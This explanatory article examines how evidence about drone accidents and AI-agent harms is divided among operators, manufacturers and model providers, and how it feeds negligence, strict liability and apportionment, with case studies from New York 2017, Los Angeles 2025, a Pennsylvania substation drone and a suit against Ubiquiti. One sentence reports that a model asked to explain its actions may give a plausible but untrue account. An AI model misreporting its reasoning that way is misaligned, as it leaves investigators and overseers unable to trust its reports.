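# Operator or manufacturer? What drone accidents and drone forensics suggest about responsibility for AI harms

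## Who holds the evidence, and how evidence becomes responsibility

Several companies usually contribute to a small drone or an AI agent. When the drone or agent causes harm, each company holds part of the record of what happened, and an investigator or court has to combine those parts before it can hold anyone responsible.

A roofing firm flies a drone along a route that an employee planned in another company's app, and the drone leaves the route and injures a passer-by. The firm, as the operator, has the controller and the phone. The drone's manufacturer can decode the flight log, which records position, commands and errors. The app company, as the software provider, has the planned route on its server.

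A wholesaler tells an AI accounts assistant to pay the month's bills, and the assistant pays a forged invoice. The wholesaler (the user) has the bank statement. The firm that built and sold the assistant (the product company) has a log of the commands it sent. The company that trained the underlying model and sells access to it (the model provider) knows which version was running that day. Because the wholesaler started and directed the assistant, it is also the assistant's operator, much as the roofing firm is the drone's operator.

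### Act, cause and payment

People often confuse three questions: who performed an act, what caused the harm, and who must pay for it. Attribution means answering either of the first two from evidence. Deciding who must pay is a matter of law.

Suppose the roofing firm's flight log contains a command to descend, two seconds before the impact. An account name on the phone might identify the person at the controls, but the log entry does not. The entry also does not prove that the command caused the crash, since a motor may already have been failing. If the employee made a careless mistake, the firm will normally have to pay, because employers are legally responsible for their employees' carelessness at work.

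After a drone accident, the pilot is often nearby. *Best Practices for Drone Forensics*, a guide for forensic examiners from the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), lists bystanders with controllers shouting "hey! my drone!" among the things to note at the scene. Investigators then still need to find the cause, and *Who Watches the New Watchmen?* (Mantas and Patsakis, 2021) ranks flight logs and camera footage as the most relevant evidence in such cases. After a smuggling flight, the pilot may be long gone, so the paper recommends also checking registered accounts, stored Wi-Fi networks, hardware tags, fingerprints and DNA to find the drone's owner or whoever controlled it.

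### Where the traces lie

The parties below usually hold the evidence. How long an AI company keeps its records depends on its settings, its contracts and, for some high-risk systems, legal duties to keep logs.

| System | Trace | Usual holder | What it can help establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Aircraft, with its internal memory and memory card | Operator, or whoever recovers the wreck | Flight path, faults, footage |
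| Drone | Remote controller | Operator | Flight records, paired aircraft, link to a pilot |
| Drone | Phone or tablet app | Operator has the device; manufacturer or software provider has whatever the app uploads | Flight records, user account |
| Drone | Ground control station (the computer and software for setting up and supervising a flight) | Operator | Planned mission, live readings from the aircraft |
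| Drone | Cloud account | Manufacturer or software provider, often on a third company's servers | Backed-up logs and images, sometimes logins |
| Drone | Sales records | Retailer and manufacturer | First buyer of a given serial number |
| AI | Conversation | Product company; often also the user and, for a time, the model provider | What the user asked and what the model answered |
| AI | System prompt (the product company's standing instructions to the model) | Product company; the model provider receives it with each request | What the product company told the model to do or avoid |
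| AI | Tool calls (commands that an agent sends to other programs) | Product company, or the operator if the agent runs on the operator's machines | What the agent tried to do, and in what order |
| AI | Model version | Model provider; the product company may log the name it requested | Whether the model had changed |
| AI | Provider account records | Model provider | Which customer's account sent the requests |
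| AI | Systems the agent acted on | User, or an outside company such as a bank or web host | What actually changed |

With drones, the operator holds most of the useful evidence. Mantas and Patsakis emphasize the ground control station because it contains most of the flight data and investigators can link it to an individual. Forensic research has not always focused on this equipment. *Digital Forensic Research for Analyzing Drone Pilot*, a 2023 study of a controller made by DJI, the largest drone manufacturer, counted 11 earlier studies, only 6 of which had collected data from remote controllers. Four of those 6 collected little beyond flight records, which show where a drone went better than they show who flew it.

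The software provider may be the drone's manufacturer, a separate company, or no single company at all. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2025) lists several well-known ground control programs. DJI GO comes from the aircraft's manufacturer and Pix4Dcapture from a mapping-software firm, while Mission Planner and QGroundControl are open-source projects. An open-source program running on the pilot's laptop may leave no record with any company. Some drones also have no separate manufacturer. INTERPOL's framework for responding to drone incidents describes bespoke drones that owners assemble from parts bought from different sources, with control software they choose or build themselves. The operator of such a drone is also its maker, and the parts suppliers are the closest equivalent to an outside manufacturer.

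Cloud records are harder to reach. According to SWGDE, most drone companies require users to register online and log in before flying with the company's software, but whether those logins are stored varies by company. SWGDE also warns that manufacturers may be reluctant to help when proprietary information is involved. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) points out that the servers may belong to another business, whose security the operator typically has neither the right nor the means to manage. Mantas and Patsakis add that the data may be stored in several countries, and that a cloud company will not necessarily hand them over.

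Copies in several places help when the aircraft burns or sinks, but they also create disputes. The aircraft and the ground station may give different positions for the same moment, partly because an ordinary GPS receiver is accurate only to about 1.5 metres. More seriously, Mantas and Patsakis note that most drones do not cryptographically authenticate the commands they receive, so someone could fabricate the log on either device. The operator has most of the devices and may also have the strongest reason to alter their logs, so a copy on a company's server is valuable for its independence as well as its contents.

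An AI system leaves no wreckage to recover, and nearly all the evidence in the lower half of the table is held in company accounts, so the injured person has to ask for it. Some of it exists in two copies, because a hosted model's text passes through both the product company and the model provider, and an investigator with access to both could compare them. AI systems have no good counterpart to the drone's error log. A battery warning can point to a malfunction, but a log of tool calls shows what the agent did without showing why. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) cautions that a model asked to explain itself will produce a plausible account that need not be true.

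Reed and colleagues also describe how knowledge of the risks is divided before anything goes wrong. The company that trained the model knows its limitations and known ways of failing, but not how customers will use it. The company between the developer and the user adapts the model to the setting where harm occurs, and is often smaller and less technically capable. The user understands the job best but may not know about failures that others found earlier. Some risks arise only when the parts interact, so they belong to no single company. Reed and colleagues conclude that no single actor knows all the risks, and that giving one of them every duty would make it responsible for matters outside its knowledge and control.

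### Two names to watch in the EU AI Act

Reed and colleagues call the company in the middle the "deployer", but the EU's AI Act defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The Act defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name.

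So the product company that sells the accounts assistant is often the Act's "provider", even though it trained no model, and the wholesaler is the "deployer". The Act treats the model provider separately, as the provider of a general-purpose AI model. Someone who uses a chatbot for private purposes is not a deployer. A contract clause that requires "the deployer" to keep the logs could therefore mean the product company or its customer, depending on which vocabulary the drafter used.

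### How a finding becomes a bill

The default route to compensation in American law is negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. According to *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025), the injured person must show that someone was careless and that this caused the harm. One test of care, named after the judge Learned Hand, compares the cost of a precaution with the expected cost of the harm it would prevent. If a motor inspection costs 2,000 dollars and would remove a 1 percent chance of a 500,000-dollar injury, the expected harm is 5,000 dollars, so skipping the inspection is negligent by this test. An injured passer-by would have difficulty proving the 1 percent figure, because the best source for it is likely to be failure statistics held by the manufacturer.

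Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm even without proof of carelessness. American law imposes it for manufacturing defects, where one unit leaves the factory different from its design, such as a drone with a badly soldered motor connection. A design defect is present in every unit, and courts usually ask whether the maker could reasonably have made the product safer, which is close to asking whether it was careless. Makers must also warn users of risks. The evidence a claimant needs depends on the type of defect. An expert can often find bad solder in the wreckage, but a design claim tends to require the maker's test results and the alternatives it considered.

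Most wrong AI outputs come from training, Herbosch observes, so courts would usually treat them as design defects. Herbosch would rather treat poor training data that lead to inadequate performance as the equivalent of a manufacturing defect, and make the developer strictly liable. The argument is about incentives: developers can generally reduce the risk most cheaply and spread the cost through their prices. Herbosch does not want them to carry everything, since a doctor who knows a tool's error rate and relies on it anyway is the person best able to prevent that harm. Strict liability would spare the claimant the inquiry into how carefully the developer worked, but someone would still have to show that the data were bad and that they led to the harm. (The EU's new product liability rules, which treat software as a product, ease some of that burden.)

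Missing records cause the most difficulty when a victim has to prove causation. Herbosch points to medical malpractice law for a partial remedy. When nobody can tell whether proper treatment would have saved a patient, courts may award damages for the lost chance. If the loss was 100,000 and there was a 30 percent probability that the doctor's failure caused it, the award would be 30,000. The EU considered a different way to help victims of AI harm, which was to presume that a proven fault had caused a proven harm, but did not adopt it.

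A component maker, a company whose part goes into someone else's product, has narrower liability. In American law it is generally liable if the part itself was defective, or if it played a substantial role in fitting the part into the product and the way the part was fitted made the product defective. This test is easier to apply to a drone's battery cell than to an AI model that a product company uses over the internet, because the model's provider keeps running it after the sale and can change it.

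When more than one party is liable, a court may have to apportion responsibility, which means dividing it among them, usually in percentages. Joint and several liability lets the injured person collect the whole loss from any one of the responsible parties.

Say the passer-by's loss is 100,000, and a court assigns 60 percent to the roofing firm, 30 percent to the manufacturer and 10 percent to the software provider. The roofing firm is bankrupt and has no insurance.

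Under joint and several liability, the passer-by can collect the full 100,000 from the manufacturer. The manufacturer can then reclaim 10,000 from the software provider, but its claim for 60,000 against the roofing firm is worthless, so it ends up paying 90,000. Some legal systems would instead divide the missing 60,000 between the two solvent companies in proportion to their shares, three to one. The passer-by would still receive the full 100,000, but the manufacturer would pay 75,000 and the software provider 25,000.

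If each party is liable only for its own share, the manufacturer pays 30,000, the software provider pays 10,000, and the passer-by does not recover the remaining 60,000. US states differ over which rule to apply, and several combine them. Texas generally imposes joint and several liability only on a defendant with more than 50 percent of the responsibility. In this example, only the bankrupt firm exceeds that threshold, so the passer-by again recovers just 40,000.

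The software provider therefore has more at stake than its 10 percent share suggests. Under full joint and several liability, it could face a demand for 100,000 if the court finds it 10 percent responsible, but it would owe nothing if the court finds it not responsible. The finding may depend on whether the planned route is still stored on the provider's server.

### Why safety investigations stay out of lawsuits

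Public accident investigators can compel the companies to produce the evidence they hold, so they are better placed than most claimants to combine it into one record. A safety investigation looks for causes to prevent a repeat, and does not decide blame or damages. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents. Its investigation rules (2021) allow it to subpoena evidence, including personal electronic devices, and give it sole authority to decide when and how to test that evidence and extract the data. The operator must preserve the wreckage and records after any accident it has to report.

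The Board may also invite companies whose staff or products were involved to join as parties and provide technical experts. These companies agree in the NTSB's *Investigation Party Form* not to withhold any relevant information. Lawyers and people who represent claimants or insurers cannot serve as party representatives, so a manufacturer's engineer may take part in the investigation while the injured person has no representative.

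Section 1154(b) of title 49 of the United States Code prohibits anyone from putting any part of a Board accident report into evidence, or using it, in a civil action for damages over a matter the report mentions. However, the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) lets litigants use the factual reports of the Board's investigators, which it distinguishes from the Board's own report. The text that FindLaw carried in January 2025 keeps this distinction. A claimant can therefore use the investigators' reading of the flight data, but needs their own expert to say what it proves.

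Companies have used the bar against claimants. In *In Re Air Crash Disaster at Sioux City, Iowa* (1991), before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, the claimants planned to offer the Board's report at trial. The engine manufacturer, General Electric, and the operator, United Airlines, both asked the court to exclude it, though they might have been expected to blame each other. A party also can't easily introduce the report through an expert. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Tech*, in which a federal court in Washington State struck out both the NTSB report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it, despite the argument that facts from an NTSB investigation are admissible.

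Australia restricts the use of investigation reports more widely. Under section 27 of the *Transport Safety Investigation Act 2003*, reports by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) are inadmissible in both criminal and civil proceedings, with an exception for coroners' inquiries. ATSB's *Agency overview* accordingly excludes apportioning blame, or providing a means to determine liability, from the agency's functions. ATSB's *Aviation safety investigation in Australia* explains that avoiding blame helps to keep safety information flowing. Under the Act, a witness may not refuse to answer on the ground of self-incrimination, but no court may admit the answer, or anything obtained through it, against that person, unless the charge is that the answer was false. This protection covers only individuals, so a company that hands over its server logs does not get it.

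Britain has a similar arrangement for health care. The statutory provisions on *The Health Services Safety Investigations Body* make its reports inadmissible in liability cases, employment tribunals and regulatory proceedings, unless the High Court orders otherwise.

Drone accidents also may not be investigated at all. The ATSB places remotely piloted aircraft above 25 kilograms in the second of its five priority groups and small ones in the last. Someone hurt by an ordinary camera drone may therefore have no official investigation to draw on, and would have to obtain the logs from the operator and the companies through the lawsuit itself.

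## A drone hits an army helicopter, New York, 2017

In September 2017 a small camera drone hit an army helicopter near New York City. Within three months the NTSB had identified the pilot and attributed the collision to the way he flew. It also learned that the drone's manufacturer, DJI, had switched off the feature that could have warned him to stay out of that airspace.

### From a broken motor to a pilot

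On the evening of 21 September, two Black Hawk helicopters were flying low over the water off Staten Island. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, the co-pilot of the leading helicopter saw a drone appear close by and immediately tried to descend, but did not have time to avoid it. The crew landed safely in New Jersey with a dented rotor blade and cracks around a window frame.

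One of the drone's motors and part of an arm had lodged in the helicopter. The Army gave them to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airspace, and the FAA passed them to the NTSB. The motor had a serial number, and DJI's sales records helped investigators trace it to the pilot. This worked because he had bought the drone, a Phantom 4, directly from DJI. If he had bought it second-hand, the records would have led to someone else.

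The drone's pilot was a 58-year-old hobbyist who did not know about the collision until the NTSB contacted him. He had lost the signal, waited about half an hour for the drone to come back, and assumed it had crashed in the water. Five days later he bought another drone. He gave the logs from the tablet he had used to fly to the investigators, who compared them with air traffic control radar and the helicopter's recorded data.

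| Time | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 19:11:34 | Drone takes off from the Brooklyn shore and climbs to 292 feet | Tablet log |
| 19:14:30 | Helicopters pass about a mile from the pilot, with the drone beyond them in the same line of sight | Radar and tablet log |
| 19:15:30 | Drone stops near Hoffman Island and hovers for about two minutes | Tablet log |
| 19:19:15 | Pilot presses the return-to-home button | Tablet log |
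| 19:19:51 | Battery warning: only enough charge left to fly straight back | Tablet log |
| 19:20:18 | Log ends just west of Hoffman Island | Tablet log, matching radar and helicopter data |

The match in the last row is important because an operator can alter a log. This pilot had no access to the radar or the helicopter's data, and both matched the tablet's record of where the drone was when the log stopped.

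The tablet also contained evidence against him. He told investigators he knew drones should stay below 400 feet, but the logs showed he had flown above 547 feet earlier that evening, 1.8 miles away. On the collision flight he sent the drone about 2.5 miles out and followed it on the tablet's map, so he could see neither the drone nor the helicopters. The NTSB concluded that the collision probably happened because he had deliberately flown the drone out of his sight and so failed to notice and avoid the helicopter. It listed his incomplete knowledge of regulations and safe practice as a contributing factor.

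The NTSB found no evidence of a mechanical or software problem with the drone. It had little of the drone to examine, so that finding depends heavily on the tablet logs and the drone pilot's statement that nothing had seemed wrong.

### The warnings DJI had switched off

The pilot said he relied on DJI's app to tell him whether he could fly. Two temporary flight restrictions covered Hoffman Island that evening, one for the United Nations General Assembly and one for a presidential visit to New Jersey, and both prohibited drones. The presidential restriction had a radius of 30 nautical miles. The pilot took off 30.35 miles from its centre and flew to a point 29.22 miles from it, so he crossed the boundary during the flight, and nothing on his screen showed it.

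DJI's geofencing system, GEO, normally showed such restrictions on the map. It warned the pilot and limited flight by default, although a pilot with permission could unlock the area through a verified DJI account. In August 2017 a fault stopped some users from unlocking certain areas. After many complaints, DJI turned off temporary restrictions in GEO so that authorised pilots could continue work such as firefighting and disaster recovery. DJI did not tell users, and it did not restore the function until October.

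The NTSB nevertheless attributed the collision to the pilot. It reasoned that GEO was advisory and that pilots are always responsible for complying with airspace restrictions. It also doubted that the warning would have reached this pilot. His tablet had Wi-Fi but no mobile data connection, so he would have had to download the warning before leaving for the shore, while the restriction was active.

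The point about pilots' duties is correct under aviation rules, but it does not settle whether DJI acted carefully. The point about the tablet is weaker, because the pilot could have connected at home that afternoon. The NTSB said only that he was unlikely to have had the information at the time of the flight. It does not decide liability, so it did not need to pursue this further, but a court hearing a claim against DJI would have needed to know when the tablet was last online.

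It would also have needed DJI's records. A screen with no warning looks the same whether the airspace is open or the warnings are off, so the pilot's tablet alone could not have shown what DJI had done. Similarly, a company that hosts an AI model can change a safeguard after the sale without leaving a trace in the customer's logs.

### What examiners recover, and how they decode it

The New York investigators had the tablet but almost none of the aircraft. Police often have the reverse problem, with a crashed drone and no pilot. *Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Forensic Investigation Process* (Roder, Choo and Le-Khac, 2018) works through an example using a damaged DJI Phantom 3 that came without a phone or controller.

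They started with the outside of the drone. Someone had removed the camera, and with it the memory card that usually holds photos and video. Fishing wire between the landing legs suggested that the drone had carried a load, and a broken propeller suggested that it had been flying when it crashed.

The flight logs were on a second memory card, attached to the main circuit board. The examiners copied the card with EnCase, a standard forensic program, and confirmed that the copy was exact. The card held ten log files in DJI's own format. EnCase could read only the files' dates. DatCon, a free program for interpreting DJI logs, extracted dates, GPS positions and other flight data from all but the most recent file, which it could not open.

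That file was the one most likely to cover the crash. A Phantom 3 closes a log only when it opens the next one, so the log of its last flight stays unfinished until someone switches the drone on again. The examiners left the original card unaltered, put a copy into the drone, and turned it on and off. This closed the file, and DatCon could then produce a spreadsheet of positions, heights and battery levels, and a flight path for Google Earth.

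Switching on a drone with its original card inside can destroy evidence. SWGDE warns in its March 2024 draft guidance that some popular models start a new log whenever they have power and delete old logs to make room. It also recommends keeping a seized drone in a container that blocks radio signals, in case someone tries to wipe it remotely.

Anyone writing a decoder has to work out which parts of the file hold data such as the time, position and motor speeds, and undo any encryption. Mantas and Patsakis describe one such tool, DROP, which other researchers built by studying a Phantom 3. They caution that a manufacturer's changes to later products can make these methods obsolete. Enthusiasts wrote many of the available tools, and Roder and colleagues note that a court may refuse evidence from a program that nobody has validated for forensic use. SWGDE recommends testing each tool on data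 whose contents are already known and checking its results with a second tool.

The evidence available also depends on which device the examiner has. Roder and colleagues got motor speeds and battery use from the logs on DJI aircraft, but much less from DJI's app on a tablet. A tablet log like the one in New York can therefore show where a drone went and still be poor evidence of whether a motor was failing. Other makes store data differently. The Yuneec Typhoon H keeps its flight log on the ground control station, so an examiner who has only the aircraft may get the video but no log. The manufacturer's cloud service, if there is one, may have a backup, but the examiner needs legal authority to search it.

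Even a correctly decoded log can be wrong. SWGDE notes that the recorded positions may be inaccurate if the drone's GPS was not properly calibrated at start-up. It advises examiners to compare those positions with the place where the drone was found, the drone's video, and the GPS records of other connected devices.

### From the aircraft to a person

Examiners match a controller or phone to an aircraft by looking for traces that each has left on the other. The aircraft may hold details of the controller, phones and online accounts it has connected to, as well as the serial numbers of its batteries. The phone may hold its own log of the same flights. If both devices recorded a take-off at the same second from the same car park, they were almost certainly used together.

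This connects two machines, and perhaps an account, but it does not show who was flying. Although an account identifies the person who registered it, a teenager may fly with a parent's phone, a company's pilots may share one login, and a thief may fly a drone that is still linked to its owner. Roder and colleagues advise investigators to check an expensive drone against recent reports of theft. They note that people usually leave a drone behind when it crashes, whereas police tend to seize a phone from its user or an address. Buying a drone also traditionally required no registration or payment plan, so there was less paperwork linking it to anyone.

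Investigators therefore need evidence that places a person at the controls. In the authors' experience, the first images on a drone's memory card often show the suspect learning how the camera works. Earlier flights may start from the suspect's home. Fingerprints and DNA can show who handled the aircraft, though not necessarily on the day in question. In New York, investigators needed none of this because the pilot said in an interview that he had been flying.

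### Does adding a geofence create a duty?

A manufacturer can build some airspace rules into a drone instead of leaving them all to the pilot. DJI introduced geofencing in 2013 and strengthened it over the next few years. The version Fortune (2015) described compared the drone's GPS position with a map of restricted areas and kept the drone out of them, though users with verified accounts could unlock some areas.

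Cooper (2015), in *Liability concerns for drone co's imposing technical measures*, argued that a company with no geofence would probably not be liable when a pilot entered a no-fly zone, unless a defect had sent the drone there, but that a company that added a geofence might be liable if it failed. Cooper was a legal executive at PrecisionHawk, a drone company with an interest in the answer, and cited no court decisions. If Cooper is right, though, manufacturers have a reason to leave safety features out.

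American negligence law gives it some support. A company that chooses to protect people without having a duty to do so must generally use reasonable care. It can be liable if its carelessness made the danger worse or if someone was harmed because people relied on the protection. The New York pilot did rely on the app, and DJI had turned off part of it without telling him. That would have given the Army a better argument against DJI than if DJI had never offered warnings. DJI could have answered that it told users that GEO was advisory and that they had to check official sources themselves.

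A manufacturer that adds no safety features may still face liability, because a claimant can allege a design defect. Exponent's *How Can We Reconstruct a Drone Crash?* describes such a lawsuit, brought after a drone crashed at a pool party and injured a child and a relative. One claim was that the drone lacked collision-avoidance technology. Cooper's contrast between the two companies is therefore too sharp, since the one without a geofence may have to defend leaving it out.

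### Los Angeles, January 2025

On 9 January 2025, while wildfires burned around Los Angeles, Peter Akemann drove to a parking structure in Santa Monica and launched a drone from the top floor to look at the damage. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025) gives the facts he admitted. He flew the drone at least 2,500 metres towards the Palisades Fire and lost sight of it, and it hit a firefighting plane from Quebec carrying two crew members. The collision left a hole about 3 by 6 inches in the left wing. The plane landed safely, but NBC 7 San Diego reported that all other aerial firefighting stopped while officials checked for more drones.

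The drone was a DJI Mini 3 Pro, according to AIN's *Drone Pilot Who Crashed LA Fire Bomber Sentenced* (2025). Drones in its class, which weigh less than 250 grams, may not have to use Remote ID, the signal that broadcasts a drone's identity and its pilot's location. The FBI therefore expected to have to "work backwards through investigative means", as quoted in The Verge's *DJI will no longer stop drones from flying over airports*. Akemann did not admit that the drone was his until agents had searched his home, a prosecutor said in Courthouse News' *LA County man gets two weeks over drone crash* (2025). His lawyer said Akemann had assumed the drone had hit a tree or run out of power. The New York pilot had assumed much the same, and in both cases investigators learned from the wreckage that there was a pilot to look for.

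Akemann pleaded guilty to unsafe operation of an unmanned aircraft, a misdemeanour. The judge sentenced him to 14 days in prison, saying that his recklessness could have brought down the plane and that others needed deterring. He also had to pay a $9,500 fine and $147,000 in restitution, which covered the repairs and the rent Los Angeles County paid for the plane while it was grounded. KYMA's *Man who flew drone into a firefighting aircraft during Palisades Fire sentenced* reports that he also received 30 days of home confinement and two years of supervised release, and that the authorities saw no sign that he had meant to hit the plane.

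It is harder to establish whether DJI's geofence should have stopped him. His attorneys said he had relied on it and alleged that it failed, according to a news report quoted in a discussion between Let'sgoflying! and other members of a pilots' forum. There are at least two other possible explanations. The drone may never have downloaded the restriction. Hunterbrook's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* quotes a specialist site, DroneXL, as saying that DJI drones needed an internet connection before take-off to receive new temporary restrictions. The same requirement was the weak point in 2017. Or the collision may have happened outside the restricted area. Moore, in *DJI replaces geofences with advisories*, wrote that the plane's flight path appeared to have stayed clear of it, but Firehouse's *Pilot of Drone that Hit 'Super Scooper'*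 (2025) reports that the authorities placed the drone in restricted airspace.

The drone's logs and DJI's servers could probably have settled this, but Akemann pleaded guilty, so there was no trial. According to the database entry copied in RecallCheck's *Bombardier Inc., Canadair CL-215-6B11*, the NTSB did not determine a probable cause and does not plan to publish a report. In 2017, by contrast, an NTSB report made it public that DJI's warnings had been disabled.

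### Does removing a geofence end the duty?

Four days after the Los Angeles collision, DJI stopped blocking flights in most restricted areas of the United States. DJI (2025) announced that its apps would show FAA data and alert pilots near controlled airspace but let them decide whether to fly, in line with "the operator bearing final responsibility". DJI said it had planned the update months earlier, and it had made the same change in several European countries in 2024.

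DJI gave practical reasons as well. Pilots who had received instant approval from the FAA still had to apply to DJI and wait for a manual review, which delayed everyone, including public safety agencies. DJI also pointed out that regulators had never made geofencing compulsory, and the FAA confirmed in SAN's *Chinese drone company won't stop users from flying over sensitive US sites* that it does not require geofencing. DJI's former head of global policy, Brendan Schulman, disagreed with the decision. In Popular Science's *New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories*, he said there was substantial evidence that automatic geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety. DJI replied to its critics that Europe had shown no evidence of increased risk, but it published no figures with that statement.

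DJI also said that GEO had always been an educational tool and never an enforcement tool. That is hard to reconcile with how the system worked. In an earlier NTSB report on a hand injury at a drone demonstration, DJI described its restricted zones as areas where the app warns the user "and flight is prevented".

The announcement probably protects DJI against one kind of claim, because a pilot who has read that the drone will no longer stop at the boundary cannot easily say they relied on it to stop. DJI was more exposed in 2017 because it turned off the warnings without telling anyone.

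The announcement is a much weaker defense against a claim that the design is defective. An injured helicopter crew would not have relied on the app, and would argue that DJI could have sold a safer drone. The claimant usually has to show that the safer design was feasible, and DJI had been selling it for over a decade. The dispute would then be about whether the block prevented enough accidents to justify the delays it caused. DJI probably has the best data on both, including how often the block kept drones out of restricted areas and how long pilots waited for permission.

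## Drone attacks whose operator cannot be found or sued

On 16 July 2020 a DJI Mavic 2, a small camera drone, crashed on a rooftop near an electricity substation in Pennsylvania. Someone had altered the drone, apparently to short-circuit the substation's equipment. The manufacturer was obvious from the model, but fifteen months later investigators still had not identified the operator.

### The substation drone

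The FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Counterterrorism Center described the case in a bulletin to police and other officials in October 2021. The War Zone's *Likely Drone Attack On U.S. Power Grid Revealed In New Intelligence Report* (2021) quotes parts of the bulletin. The drone's camera and internal memory card were missing, and someone had tried to remove its identifying markings.

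The agencies judged from the drone's design and where it came down that its operator had probably meant to damage transformers or power lines. After reviewing drone incidents since 2017, they called it the first known case in the United States of a modified drone probably aimed at energy infrastructure. The drone did no damage, according to CNN's *Drone at Pennsylvania electric substation was first to 'specifically target energy infrastructure'* (2021). It was heavily worn, which the agencies took as a sign that someone had flown it before and altered it for this one flight.

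That is reasonable evidence of intent, even without a suspect, but weaker evidence of danger. The War Zone considered it unclear how much of a threat the drone posed.

In New York, investigators had used a serial number on a broken motor to trace the pilot through DJI's sales records. The Pennsylvania operator seems to have tried to prevent that kind of search, but taking out the memory card may not have removed every flight record. *Drone Forensics* (Kovar and Bollö, 2018) reports that in 2017 DJI moved the logs on newer Mavics from a card to storage on the flight controller. If the Pennsylvania drone still held logs of its earlier flights, they could have shown where its operator usually took off.

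Investigators can also overlook evidence. Kovar's company bought a Mavic drone from a police auction site. Someone had started to take it apart and stopped, and the company found a memory card inside with more than 30 flight logs.

Sometimes the authorities find a suspect before they have a drone to examine. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes the case of Skyler Philippi, whom prosecutors accused of planning to attack a substation with explosives on a homemade drone. The FBI had learned of the alleged plan through informants and undercover staff, so it did not have to identify a suspect from wreckage.

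If the Pennsylvania attack had blacked out a town, DJI would have been the only company or person the victims could name. But DJI would have had a good defense, because American product liability law generally does not hold a manufacturer responsible for harm caused by a substantial alteration that someone else made after the sale.

### What Remote ID adds

Remote ID was not yet required in 2020. The FAA published its rule in January 2021 and began full enforcement in March 2024. A drone with built-in Remote ID broadcasts a serial number or temporary session number, its position, height and speed, and the position of its control station. Owners of older or home-built drones can fit a separate module, which broadcasts the take-off point instead of the pilot's current position.

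Anyone nearby with a suitable phone or receiver can pick up the signal, which gives the pilot's location but no name. The FAA keeps the register that links a serial number to an owner, and it can share that information with police. Police who arrive in time can go to the pilot's location and ask who is flying. If they arrive later, they need a recording of the signal, which the rule does not require anyone to make. Even with a recording, the register identifies only the drone's owner, who may not be the pilot.

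Remote ID also depends on the operator's cooperation. Someone who builds a drone generally has to fit a module before flying it outside an approved site, but nobody inspects the drone before take-off. An attacker can leave out the module, or disable the equipment on a drone bought from a shop. Remote ID is therefore most useful for finding careless pilots, such as the one in New York, who had no reason to hide.

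### What remains on a home-built drone

A home-built drone also leaves fewer company records. In *Insights to the Forensic Investigation of a Custom Built UAV*, Kumar and Kothari (2023) examined one in a simulated investigation. They point out that such a drone may have no serial number on file with a manufacturer or the government and no flight history in the cloud, and that its builder can turn off the flight log.

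Even if the drone's log is turned off, its GPS receiver may still hold its positions, because these receivers often have their own memory. Kumar and Kothari also recommend checking individual parts for serial numbers. While the drone is flying, investigators can try to intercept its radio link with the ground station, but encryption may make the data unreadable.

The battery and propellers give a rough idea of how far the drone could have flown. If they suggest 20 minutes of flight at 10 metres per second, the drone could have taken off anywhere within 12 kilometres, an area of about 450 square kilometres. That is far too large to search on foot, but the estimate could help police decide which security cameras to check.

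A part's serial number may lead to a buyer, as it did in New York. If the part passed through several resellers, the last person identified may never have dealt with the attacker. The injured person can then locate a supplier who has money, but cannot find the attacker to sue.

### Kovalenko v. Ubiquiti

Victims of a military attack may know who was behind it but have no practical way to sue them. Foreign states are generally immune from such claims in American courts. On 11 August 2026, seven Ukrainian civilians instead sued Ubiquiti, a New York company that makes networking equipment, in the federal court for the Southern District of New York. Pinsent Masons' *Ukrainians sue US manufacturer over use of tech by Russian drone 'hunters'* reports that they are asking for more than $75 million and that two of them are also suing on behalf of their children.

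DiCello Levitt's *Complaint* (2026), which the claimants' lawyers filed, describes five Russian drone attacks between September 2024 and May 2026. In the earliest, a drone dropped an explosive through the windscreen of a car in Kherson, killing a doctor and badly injuring his wife, Diana Kovalenko (an alias). Human Rights Watch has separately documented at least 45 drone strikes that appeared to target civilians deliberately in the couple's suburb and a neighbouring district.

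Ubiquiti makes radio bridges, which are antennas that carry a data connection up to 100 kilometres. It did not make the drones. The claimants allege that Russian forces use the bridges to connect reconnaissance drones, attack-drone pilots and commanders.

The United States effectively banned exports of these devices to Russia in early 2022. According to the claimants, Ubiquiti kept shipping directly to its Russian distributors until that October, then supplied them through companies in countries including Czechia, Turkey and Kazakhstan. They cite Russian customs records of $28 million in Ubiquiti imports in the 26 months after the ban, nearly 66 percent more than in the 26 months before it. They equate this sum to more than 150,000 radio bridges, but it covers all Ubiquiti products, so the number of bridges could be much lower.

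To show that Ubiquiti knew, the claimants quote its chief executive, Robert Pera, who told investors in 2014 that other distributors "more than likely move some products into Russia". Ubiquiti also paid $504,225 that year to settle a US Treasury case over products that had reached Iran. The claimants' most important allegation may be that a radio bridge reports its serial number and city when it contacts Ubiquiti's servers for a software update. Ubiquiti stopped sending updates to Russian internet addresses around September 2025, and the claimants argue that this proves it could tell where the devices were.

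DiCello Levitt makes eight legal claims. The first is negligent entrustment, which means supplying something dangerous to someone the supplier knows, or has reason to know, is likely to misuse it. Two more concern Ubiquiti's design, which included no kill switch to disable a device remotely and no whitelist to restrict use to approved devices. Three are that Ubiquiti aided and abetted the attackers, which requires actual knowledge or wilful blindness. The other two are public nuisance and negligent infliction of emotional distress.

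These are still allegations. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Ubiquiti sued by Ukrainian families over claims its tech powered Russian battlefield* reported that Ubiquiti had not responded or commented, and that no US or EU authority had charged it. In its annual report that month, Ubiquiti (2026) told investors that it takes precautions to keep its products from sanctioned buyers, but that distributors, resellers or users could still supply those buyers. The warning is general, but Ubiquiti might make a similar argument in its defense.

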